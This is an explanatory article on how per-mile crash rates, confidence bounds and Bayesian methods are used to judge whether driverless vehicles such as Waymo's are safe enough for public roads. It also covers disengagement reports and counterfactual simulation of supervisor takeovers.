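# Miles-driven event rates as evidence for putting driverless vehicles on public roads

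## What an event rate measures and which decision it informs

In road safety, an event rate is the number of events of a defined kind divided by the distance over which they could have happened. Companies that build driverless vehicles calculate rates for crashes and near-crashes, usually per million miles, and weigh them when deciding whether a vehicle may drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Researchers and regulators use the same rates to judge how the vehicles have performed since then. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which events and miles to count, and which future driving the rate applies to.

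The vehicles carry an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, from steering and braking to watching the road and reacting to it. SAE International, an engineering society whose definitions the industry has adopted, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 4, if something such as a sensor fails, the system must bring the vehicle to a low-risk state without human help, for instance by parking on a side street. Waymo (2020), a paper on the company's safety methods, adopts these definitions and excludes remote driving from what it calls driverless operation. Remote staff may give the vehicle information about a confusing scene, but the system keeps driving. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and still belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. It comes up often in this subject because, according to Scanlon,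 Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, it was the only company as of December 2025 to have published enough data for a rigorous statistical study of its crashes. They work for Waymo, as do many of the people who have written on these methods.

A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day for which its developer built it. An event rate describes only the driving that produced it, which covers some part of that domain. For example, according to Waymo's safety data page, the cities behind its published crash rates have no appreciable snowfall, so those rates provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Yet Waymo chose Denver as one of its 2026 cities and prepared with training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York (Quartz,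 2026).

### From supervised testing to public service

Waymo enters a new city in steps. Staff first drive the cars manually. Then the system drives with a trained specialist ready to take over, and later it drives without one. The first driverless trips carry employees, and later trips carry the public. In 2026, American cities were at different stages of this process. Charlotte still had specialists behind the wheel in July, according to WSOC-TV's *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026). Detroit reached driverless testing in October, according to Kast and Grainer's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026).

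Waymo completed the last steps toward public driverless service in San Diego in one summer. In early July, it announced that it would soon begin driving there without a human (Aere, 2026, *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego*). It had final approval by August 21 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*), and the first members of the public could hail a ride on September 1 (KGTV, 2026, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*). Denver and Tampa opened at about the same time, bringing the service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

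A company repeats supervised driving for a new vehicle model even when it already runs driverless cars elsewhere. While preparing its summer launches, Waymo was starting to drive its newest model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board (Waymo, 2026).

At each of these points, a company approves a release, which is one version of the software on particular hardware in a particular vehicle, for a stated use, in stated places and at a stated scale. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's approvals in these terms. An event rate therefore informs a company's decision about whether a particular version may drive a given number of miles on particular roads, which is a narrower question than whether driverless cars are safe.

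### Counting events and miles

An event can be anything that can be defined and counted, such as a scrape, a crash with an injury, or a near miss. Exposure is the driving during which the event could have occurred, and nearly all studies of automated driving measure it in miles. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles in spring and has 6 crashes that meet the chosen definition. Its rate is 6 ÷ 2, or 3 crashes per million miles. In summer, the fleet is larger, drives 8 million miles, and has 16 crashes. The number of crashes has nearly tripled, but the rate has fallen to 2 per million miles.

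Multiplying the rate by planned mileage gives a forecast of the number of events. If nothing else changes, a fleet that drives 50 million miles at 2 crashes per million miles will have about 100 crashes. A company deciding how large a fleet to run needs that number, since a low rate over a very large distance can still mean many injured people.

Some companies and journalists invert the rate and quote miles per crash. The two forms carry the same information, but readers compare them differently. Waymo's data page illustrates this with an example from *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations by researchers from universities, insurers and the industry for measuring the safety of driverless fleets. System A drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and system B drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Each beats its benchmark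 by 250,000 miles, so they look equally good. In crashes per million miles, however, A has 1 where its benchmark has 1.33, or 25% fewer, while B has 2 where its benchmark has 4, or 50% fewer. Over 10 million miles, A avoids about 3 crashes and B avoids 20.

The illusion arises because miles per crash is a reciprocal, so the same gain in miles removes fewer crashes as the starting distance grows. Psychologists have shown, in experiments that Scanlon and colleagues cite, that car buyers make the same mistake with miles per gallon. Rates per mile can also be added. Five events of one severity and ten of another per million miles make fifteen in all, while the matching distances of 200,000 and 100,000 miles between events combine to about 67,000. A rate is defined even when no events have occurred. Waymo's cars had driven 67 million driverless miles in Los Angeles by June 2026 without a crash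 that seriously injured anyone, so the observed rate is zero and miles per crash is undefined.

### From a scrape to a death

"Crash" covers a wide range of harm. Under the Standing General Order, a federal order in force since 2021, operators must report any crash of an automated vehicle that causes death, injury or property damage, however slight. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Such impacts usually leave dents and scratches. Waymo's published comparisons concentrate on more serious outcomes, and its figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 show how quickly the counts fall as severity increases. The categories overlap, and the counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates and percentages.

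| Outcome | What counts | Crashes per million miles | Approximate number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | Any road user hurt, inside or outside the Waymo vehicle | 0.67 | 183 |
| Airbag deployment, any vehicle | An airbag fires in any vehicle in the crash | 0.29 | 80 |
| Airbag deployment, Waymo vehicle | An airbag fires in the Waymo vehicle itself | 0.05 | 13 |
| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 3 |

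Airbag deployment is a useful marker of crash severity because airbags respond to the force of an impact. They deploy in a Waymo vehicle whether or not anyone is sitting in it, so empty trips between passengers do not make the rate look better than it is. The serious-injury category includes deaths because a technology that turned serious injuries into fatal ones would otherwise appear to have made the roads safer.

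Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths, because it has driven too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference from human drivers. The US had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to Scanlon and colleagues in their paper on scientific consensus. At that rate, which covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would have had only about three fewer than expected.

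The basic trade-off is that frequent events give precise rates but provide little evidence about severe harm, which matters most and is rarest. A confidence interval shows how precise a rate is by giving the range of true rates compatible with the observed count, usually at the 95% level. For the 183 injury crashes, the standard calculation for counts, which Waymo also uses, gives a fairly narrow range of about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. For the three serious crashes, it gives about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, and the top of that range is about fourteen times the bottom before rounding.

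The problem is worse early in a fleet's life. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reviews Waymo's first million driverless miles, in which the cars had 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects. Nobody reported an injury, and only two of the contacts were comparable to those in a national database of police-reported crashes with a towed vehicle. The paper also points out that the driverless data are a poor match for human data, because the fleet has plenty of observations of minor events, which people often don't report, but hardly any of severe events, for which human records are good.

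In the RAVE checklist, Scanlon and colleagues warn against using minor events as a proxy for severe ones, because minor and severe crashes have partly different causes. A system with 80% fewer scrapes may not have 80% fewer deaths. A car that brakes abruptly may often be hit from behind at low speed but rarely be in a serious crash. Another car may have no minor collisions but a rare fault in handling fast cross traffic, and the first sign of that fault could be a fatal crash. Minor events do carry some information, since some of their causes also produce serious crashes, and Favaro and colleagues describe searching them for cases that could easily have ended badly. But the count of scrapes cannot establish how far a result for scrapes carries over to deaths.

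### Prediction before release, measurement after it

Researchers distinguish prospective studies, which predict how a technology will perform, from retrospective ones, which measure how it has performed on the road. Two sets of Waymo data show the difference. In 2020 the company published 47 contact events from more than six million miles, most of them driven with a specialist on board. Of these contacts, 18 actually happened, and the other 29 came from simulations of what would probably have happened if the specialist had not taken over. In 2023 the company published data from its first million driverless miles, in which all 20 contacts happened on public roads.

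Once a company has driverless miles, it can judge its past performance by measurement, but the decision to release a new version still depends on prediction. Favaro and colleagues call that decision "by definition, a prediction", based on the driverless record of earlier software, supervised driving and simulation. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) noted that Google and Tesla kept updating their software while they accumulated miles, so the newest version had not driven the distance they claimed. Google's total then was 1.9 million miles. Waymo's driverless total is now more than a hundred times that, but the objection still applies because the miles come from a long series of releases. Waymo pools them because splitting the record by version would leave too few events in each part. The published rate is therefore an average over past systems,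 weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown.

The driving that an event rate covers also changes. Scanlon and colleagues, in the consensus paper, cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After commercial launch, they moved into denser parts of the city, and the human crash rate for the streets they used rose to more than 30% above that average. The fleet's crash rate could have risen even if the system had not changed, because the cars were driving on riskier streets. When public rides began in San Diego on September 1, 2026, any local driverless record was less than eight weeks old, and the first trips had been for employees. The expectation that the service would be safe there had to come largely from other cities and other kinds of driving.

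Earlier miles are still useful evidence about a new release, because it usually keeps most of what the previous one could do. A long record of driverless operation is also better evidence than a simulation alone. Waymo (2025) described going driverless in a new city as "routine", after comparing the system's performance there with a proven baseline and adjusting it where needed. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how similar the old and new driving are, and on whether testing would catch a fault introduced by an update. Predicted crash rates are only one of Waymo's approval criteria. The company can also roll out a release in stages and cap its miles, so that it can discover a wrong prediction before the whole fleet is using the release.

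Checking the prediction against measured rates is then slow for the worst outcomes. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one every 90 million miles. A new release that doubled that rate would still average about 45 million miles between serious crashes, and one or two extra crashes would be hard to distinguish from chance.

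## How many miles a safety claim needs

Statisticians usually analyze rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a steady average rate. If λ is the true rate per mile and m is the number of miles, the expected number of events is λm. When λ is very small, it is also the probability of an event in any one mile. The chance of driving one mile without an event is then 1 − λ, and the chance of driving m miles without one is (1 − λ)^m, which is almost exactly e^(−λm). The probability of exactly k events is e^(−λm) × (λm)^k ÷ k!.

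A fleet with no recorded events may still have an event rate above zero, because it may have avoided them by chance. The 95% upper bound is the rate λ at which the fleet would have had only a 5% chance of driving its m miles without an event. Setting that chance, e^(−λm), equal to 0.05 gives λm = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/m. For example, 10 million miles without an injury crash give an upper bound of 0.3 injury crashes per million miles.

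The same calculation works for a fleet that has had events, but with a larger number in place of 3. It is 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Each of the first few events therefore adds about half the original distance to the miles the fleet needs for the same bound.

### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By then, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none fatal. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles such a fleet would have to drive to be compared with human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 2013.

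"Driving to Safety" first calculates how far a fleet that never has a fatal crash must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The distance is 2.996 divided by the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the same formula gives only 64 million miles.

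Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock next asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. A count of x deaths has a standard deviation of about √x, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. That share reaches 0.2 at 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

Kalra and Paddock's last question was how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers if its true death rate is 20% lower. They allowed a 5% chance of finding an improvement that doesn't exist. With 5 billion miles, the test would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. Raising the chance of detecting it, called statistical power, to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

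| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

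All nine distances follow from the formulas in the paper. They are also the most favorable case, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed. But that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and by 2024 it had risen to 1.20.

The third row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Suppose human drivers would have had μ events over some distance, and the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A. The gap between the two expected counts is Aμ, which grows in proportion to the miles. The random variation in the fleet's count is about √((1 − A)μ), which grows only with the square root of the miles. The distance needed for the gap to stand out from the random variation is therefore proportional to (1 − A)/A², which is 20 for a 20% improvement and 380 for a 5% improvement. This is why Kalra and Paddock's figure for detecting a 5%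 improvement is as high as 215 billion miles.

For an 80% improvement it is only 0.31. So few deaths would occur that the approximation breaks down, but an exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles. Human drivers would average about 6.3 deaths over that distance. A fleet with an 80% lower rate would have an 87% chance of two or fewer, which is few enough to rule out the human rate. The distance is about a twentieth of that needed for a 20% improvement.

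### What Waymo's mileage shows about injuries and deaths

Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is far below its published human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. At the benchmark rate, there would be about 57 such crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles, or 58 if calculated from Waymo's unrounded percentage. Waymo's cars had three. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval for that count, 8.8 crashes, is about 85% below the expected number. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, though an error in the benchmark or the counts could change it. A fleet with a rate this low would need only about 14 million miles to have a good chance of showing that it beat the benchmark.

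The figures for single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, the benchmark implies about ten such crashes over the distance driven, so a count of zero is strong evidence. In Atlanta, it implies about two, and a fleet no safer than the benchmark would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

For deaths, Waymo's total mileage is in the same position as its Atlanta mileage. The total almost equals the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first answer, but that answer requires a fleet without deaths, and Waymo vehicles had been in at least two fatal crashes by June 2026. A tracker kept by Humanoid Liability lists one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*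 (2026) describes another in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it was entering a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider into the path of another car. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove dangerously, but crash rates of this kind include every crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault, for human drivers as well.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be more than 90% below the national human rate of 1.20 deaths, or more than twice as high. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the national average would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 37% of the time. The comparison is rough because it sets fatal crashes against deaths, and one crash can kill several people. But a better benchmark wouldn't help much,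 because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only two events. Present mileage is too low to show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, although the injury figures make it plausible.

At least one more person has died since then. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death falls outside the 271.3 million miles, which were driven through June in five other areas.

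### Koopman's twenty years

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average human driver. He started from 300 million miles, the distance the rule of three gives for a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. At six miles per ride, that is 15.6 million miles a year, so 300 million miles would take 19 years. It would take 23 years at five miles per ride and 16.5 years at seven.

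He said his estimate assumed the deployment rates of the time, which are now well out of date. Waymo had driven 96 million driverless miles by June 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. It added 175 million in the following year, including about 51 million between April and June 2026. At that latest pace, driving 300 million miles takes about a year and a half, and Waymo's running total would have passed 300 million around the end of August 2026.

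Koopman's condition of no deaths no longer holds, however, so the required distance has grown along with the fleet. After three fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 650 million miles to bring the upper bound down to 1.20 per 100 million. At its recent pace, it would reach that distance in about the spring of 2028 if it had no fourth fatal crash. Even if its true rate were 80% below the human one, the chance of avoiding a fourth until then would be only about 40%. Koopman's 20 years have therefore shrunk to a few, but he was right that Waymo could not yet use a count of deaths to support a claim that it was saving lives. The longer distances in Kalra and Paddock's table are still impractical, since 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years at about 200 million miles a year.

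### When the model's assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume independent events, but cars that share software can fail together. In April 2026, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly across Wuhan. Its cars stopped where they were, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, Understanding AI reported. A single crash can also involve two cars from one fleet. In Phoenix in November 2026, a vehicle travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026). Waymo's published rates count crashed vehicles, so a crash like this can count as two events with one cause.

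Clustering makes Poisson confidence intervals too narrow. If crashes always came in pairs, m miles without a crash would put an upper bound of 3/m on the rate of pairs, and so 6/m on the rate of crashes. Clusters can also be much larger. A fault that stays hidden until some rare condition affects a whole city at once could cause dozens of crashes in a day after hundreds of millions of crash-free miles, and no Poisson interval calculated from those miles would account for it.

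The assumption of a constant rate matters less for estimating past rates than for predicting future ones. If the rate differs from street to street but events are still independent, the total count still follows a Poisson distribution, and dividing it by the miles driven gives a fair estimate of the average rate over those miles. That average may not hold for a different mix of roads. On Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, the lowest of the five cities. Phoenix supplied 40% of the company's driverless miles up to December 2025, but only about a quarter of the miles it added in the next six months. As Phoenix's share of the driving falls, the fleet's past average becomes a less reliable guide to its future rate.

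The software has changed too. Waymo's federal report on the Tempe death, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), lists the system as fifth generation, version 10. A report on an injury crash in May 2026, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists version 11. Each version may include many smaller updates. A strict reading of the Poisson model would restart the mileage count at each release. Pooling all the miles assumes that the updates did not materially change the event rate.

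### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) traces a similar problem to a 1990s debate about civil aviation, where the required safety was so high that no affordable amount of testing could demonstrate it. Some of the confidence had to come from other evidence, such as the system's design and the quality of its verification. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. An assessor describes what is known before the test as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the results.

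With few or no failures, the number of miles needed depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few limited beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the system has met its engineering goal. Among the many priors that fit those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

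In their main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the claim to be proved is only that the rate is no higher than the human one. For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts all of the 90% exactly at the goal. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, since a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind of unsafe system to expose. Clean miles then count against the second possibility much more than against the first. If θ is the prior confidence, g the goal, h the human rate and n the number of clean miles, the final confidence is

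θe^(−gn) ÷ [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn)].

With θ at 90%, this probability reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. With θ at 10%, it takes 476 million miles. The 95% also means something different in each method. For Kalra and Paddock, it means that a fleet whose rate is above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. For Zhao and colleagues, it is the probability that the fleet's rate is below the bound, given the record and the stated beliefs.

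The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior confidence, and deaths can eliminate it. After one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of 0.41 per 100 million miles, while the classical method they use for comparison needs 243 million. Applied to two fatal crashes, their formula requires about 3 billion miles just to show parity with human drivers. This is because the worst prior changes after a death. It now places the 90% confidence at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which they set at one death per million billion miles, and a system that safe would almost never have been in a fatal crash.

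That floor suits deaths caused by the vehicle's own rare failures. It is far too low for a count that includes every motorcyclist who hits a car from behind, since no car can prevent all such crashes. The engineering goal looks unrealistic for the same reason. A fleet 100 times safer than human drivers would have had only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of two or more fatal crashes in Waymo's mileage. The 69 million miles therefore illustrate the method well, but Waymo could not use the figure.

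### How far old miles count for a new version

Zhao and colleagues apply the same method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim of parity, and the developer releases a new one. The number of miles the new version must drive without a death depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is 100% confident, all of the old miles count and the new version need not drive any. At 99% confidence it must drive 19 million miles, and at 80% it must drive 170 million.

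The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch. The paradox arises because the assessor had strong direct evidence about the old version's design, but knows the new one only through its likely resemblance to the old. More miles driven by the old version don't always help, because an extremely long clean record suggests that it was exceptionally safe, which makes it more likely that a doubtful update has made things worse.

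A drop from 99% to 80% confidence that an update did no harm adds about 150 million miles to the number needed, so the evidence has to be very good. The same calculation applies to a move to a new city.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a milder case, in which the same software moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous and has some direct confidence in the system's summer performance. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. They leave software updates for future work, so their result can't be used to discount miles from an older release.

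A conservative prior also does not make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly in a car's driving or by missing a real danger. They show that if the log records a failure but not which kind, a cautious assessor may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Mileage totals often have the same weakness, since they record a crash without its cause. Salako and Muhammad also describe confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for dealing with uncertain claims. A developer deploys in stages and at each stage estimates only the chance that the fleet will get through the next limited period without a failure. Few people are exposed while the evidence is weak, and each period without a failure supports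 a somewhat longer prediction.

### Objections to the RAND argument

In a detailed criticism of Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the website Driverless Future argued, among other things, that they should have counted fatal crashes and not deaths, because the number of people who die in a crash depends on much besides the driver. This is right, but there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths, so the human rate falls to 1.03 per 100 million miles on 2015 figures, and the required distance rises slightly, to 291 million miles.

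The site also argues that miles are a poor measure of exposure, since American interstate highways carry about a quarter of the traffic but have only about 12% of fatal crashes. It suggests counting hours or intersections instead. Doing so would make comparisons fairer and stop companies from collecting easy highway miles, but measuring a death rate to within 20% would still take 96 deaths.

Its main objection is that crashes of different severity are correlated. A car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so a few million miles of data on minor crashes are already some evidence about deaths. This is a fair reason for optimism, and Waymo's record fits it, with large reductions at every level of severity. But it can't replace counting deaths, because the size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars have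 had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in conflicts with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. The effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people once the cars are driverless, and the motorcyclist in Tempe died after a rear-end collision.

Driverless Future also objects that the failure rate of a driverless fleet is not constant, because the developer can correct a fault in every car after a single crash, or ground the whole fleet at once. These are advantages over human drivers, who don't learn from each other's crashes in this way, and they lower the expected harm from releasing a car that turns out to be worse than predicted. But they don't make the current version's safety easier to prove, because each correction produces new software with a shorter record, and Koopman points out that an update can also introduce a defect.

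The last objection is that if driverless cars are safer, people die in preventable crashes while developers collect proof. Kalra and Paddock discuss the error of failing to recognize a safer car, and note that a looser standard, requiring only proof that a car is not much worse than human drivers, could take fewer miles. They also recommend pilot programs, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. They argued that test driving could not prove safety in terms of deaths before release, and Waymo's experience supports this, since the company got most of its driverless miles by carrying the public.

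## Estimating driverless crashes from supervised drives

Before a developer deploys driverless cars, nearly all of its evidence from public roads comes from supervised driving. The crash count from these drives leaves out the crashes that the supervisor prevented, so the developer has to add them to predict a driverless crash rate.

Suppose a supervised fleet had A contacts with other road users or objects, and its supervisors took over D times. If a share p of the takeovers prevented a contact, the fleet would have had about A + pD contacts without supervision. A company can count A and D from its logs, but it has to estimate p because it can't observe what would have happened without the takeovers.

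### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, the best-known public figure on test fleets was the disengagement rate, the number of switches from automated to manual driving per mile. This rate is D without p. From 2014, California required companies testing on its roads to report their automated miles and disengagements every year. Legally, a switch counted as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

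The reports encouraged people to rank companies. In 2016, nine companies had 2,578 disengagements between them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo drove more than 95% of the miles but had only 124 disengagements, or one every 5,100 miles. The other eight together averaged at least one every 14 miles.

Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, from 0.18 to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, or one every 11,017 miles, and took this as evidence that its cars were handling a wide variety of situations better. In the same post, it called disengagements "actually a good thing" when cars were entering new territory or learning new skills. A year later, the company said the metric "does not provide relevant insights", according to Reuters' *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports* (2020).

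If the roads and the supervisors stay the same, fewer disengagements probably mean better software. But a fleet that starts driving in rain may have more of them even though its software has improved. At Aurora, another developer, the rate fell only from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles between two annual reports. *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020) says that over the same period its cars began to encounter about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians per mile. Aurora's rate was still more than 100 times the one Waymo had announced a year earlier, so Urmson, who ran Aurora, had a motive for dismissing comparisons between the companies' rates. But he was right that a rate measured on an empty highway is weak evidence of how a car will perform in a dense city.

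Companies also had latitude in what they counted. Critics complained that the definition left them room to withhold events, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. Brad Templeton, who once worked on Google's car project, describes several kinds of takeover in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*. A supervisor may prevent a collision, or may fear one that the car would have avoided. The software may detect a fault and ask for help, or the car may be holding up traffic and the supervisor takes over to be polite. A company with cautious supervisors will have many takeovers that did not prevent a collision.

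Testing outside California and driving under a commercial permit did not count. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, pointed out that a company could improve its figure by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. He called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives they created.

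### Uber's target of 13 miles

In March 2018, a supervised Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Later that month, Wakabayshi (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that Uber had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. Readers have often mistaken Uber's target for the average its cars achieved, as Boing Boing (2018) did. The comparison with Waymo is also inexact, because Waymo's number came from reports under California's definition, while Uber's came from internal documents about driving in another state, and Uber may have counted interventions more broadly.

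A team can meet a target like this by improving the car, choosing easier routes, or encouraging supervisors to leave the system in control for longer, which makes the test more dangerous. Uber's Arizona staff hoped to drive the company's new chief executive without an intervention. He had considered closing the program, and they saw his visit as a critical chance to show progress. Meanwhile, Uber had begun sending test drivers out alone instead of in pairs.

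This does not show that supervisors held back to protect the figure, and the fatal crash seems to have had a simpler cause. The supervisor had been watching a television talent show for 42 minutes, according to a police report described by Fortune (2018). Her inattention is still a warning about supervised data, because the intervention rate can be low either because the system is good or because the supervisor isn't watching the road.

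Fortune also describes an email that Robbie Miller, the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations, sent to senior managers days before the death. He complained that the cars were often in accidents and should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". The cars would have hit things more often without supervisors, but the number of interventions cannot show how much more often. If the supervisors intervened every 13 miles and one intervention in 1,000 prevented a contact, the cars would have hit something about every 7,000 miles on their own. If one in 100 did, they would have hit something about every 1,200 miles.

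### What California collects now

California abolished its requirement for disengagement reports under new rules on April 28, 2026. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had published what appears to be the last annual set that February, covering more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

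The California DMV explains the change in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It accepted the industry's argument that supervisors often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons that have little to do with safety. It also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, which is much broader than the legal definition. Since even the regulator described the rule loosely, it is not surprising that companies applied it differently.

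Companies that test with a supervisor must now report miles driven, hard braking, and takeovers made in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies with driverless cars must report each time one stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, under the schedule in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

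The new category should exclude many takeovers that prevented nothing, but it may also exclude some that a crash estimate needs. These are takeovers after otherwise working software makes a single bad decision, such as pulling out in front of a truck. The definition leaves unclear whether such a decision counts as a malfunction.

### Replaying a takeover

Counterfactual simulation estimates p by modeling, for each takeover, what would have happened if the supervisor had done nothing. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) explain how Waymo used it in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Unlike a simulation with wholly synthetic traffic, this method uses real events up to the takeover and has to predict only the next few seconds.

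Waymo's engineers give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the sensor recordings. They run the software from that point to calculate the path the car would have followed, then compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else on the road. If the simulated car and another road user would have occupied the same space at the same time, they might have collided.

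If the simulated Waymo overlaps a recorded road user in a replay, that does not establish that they would have crashed, because the other people on the road were responding to what the supervisor did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The supervisor sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, which leaves out the takeover, the Waymo keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives into it, though a real driver would probably have slowed too.

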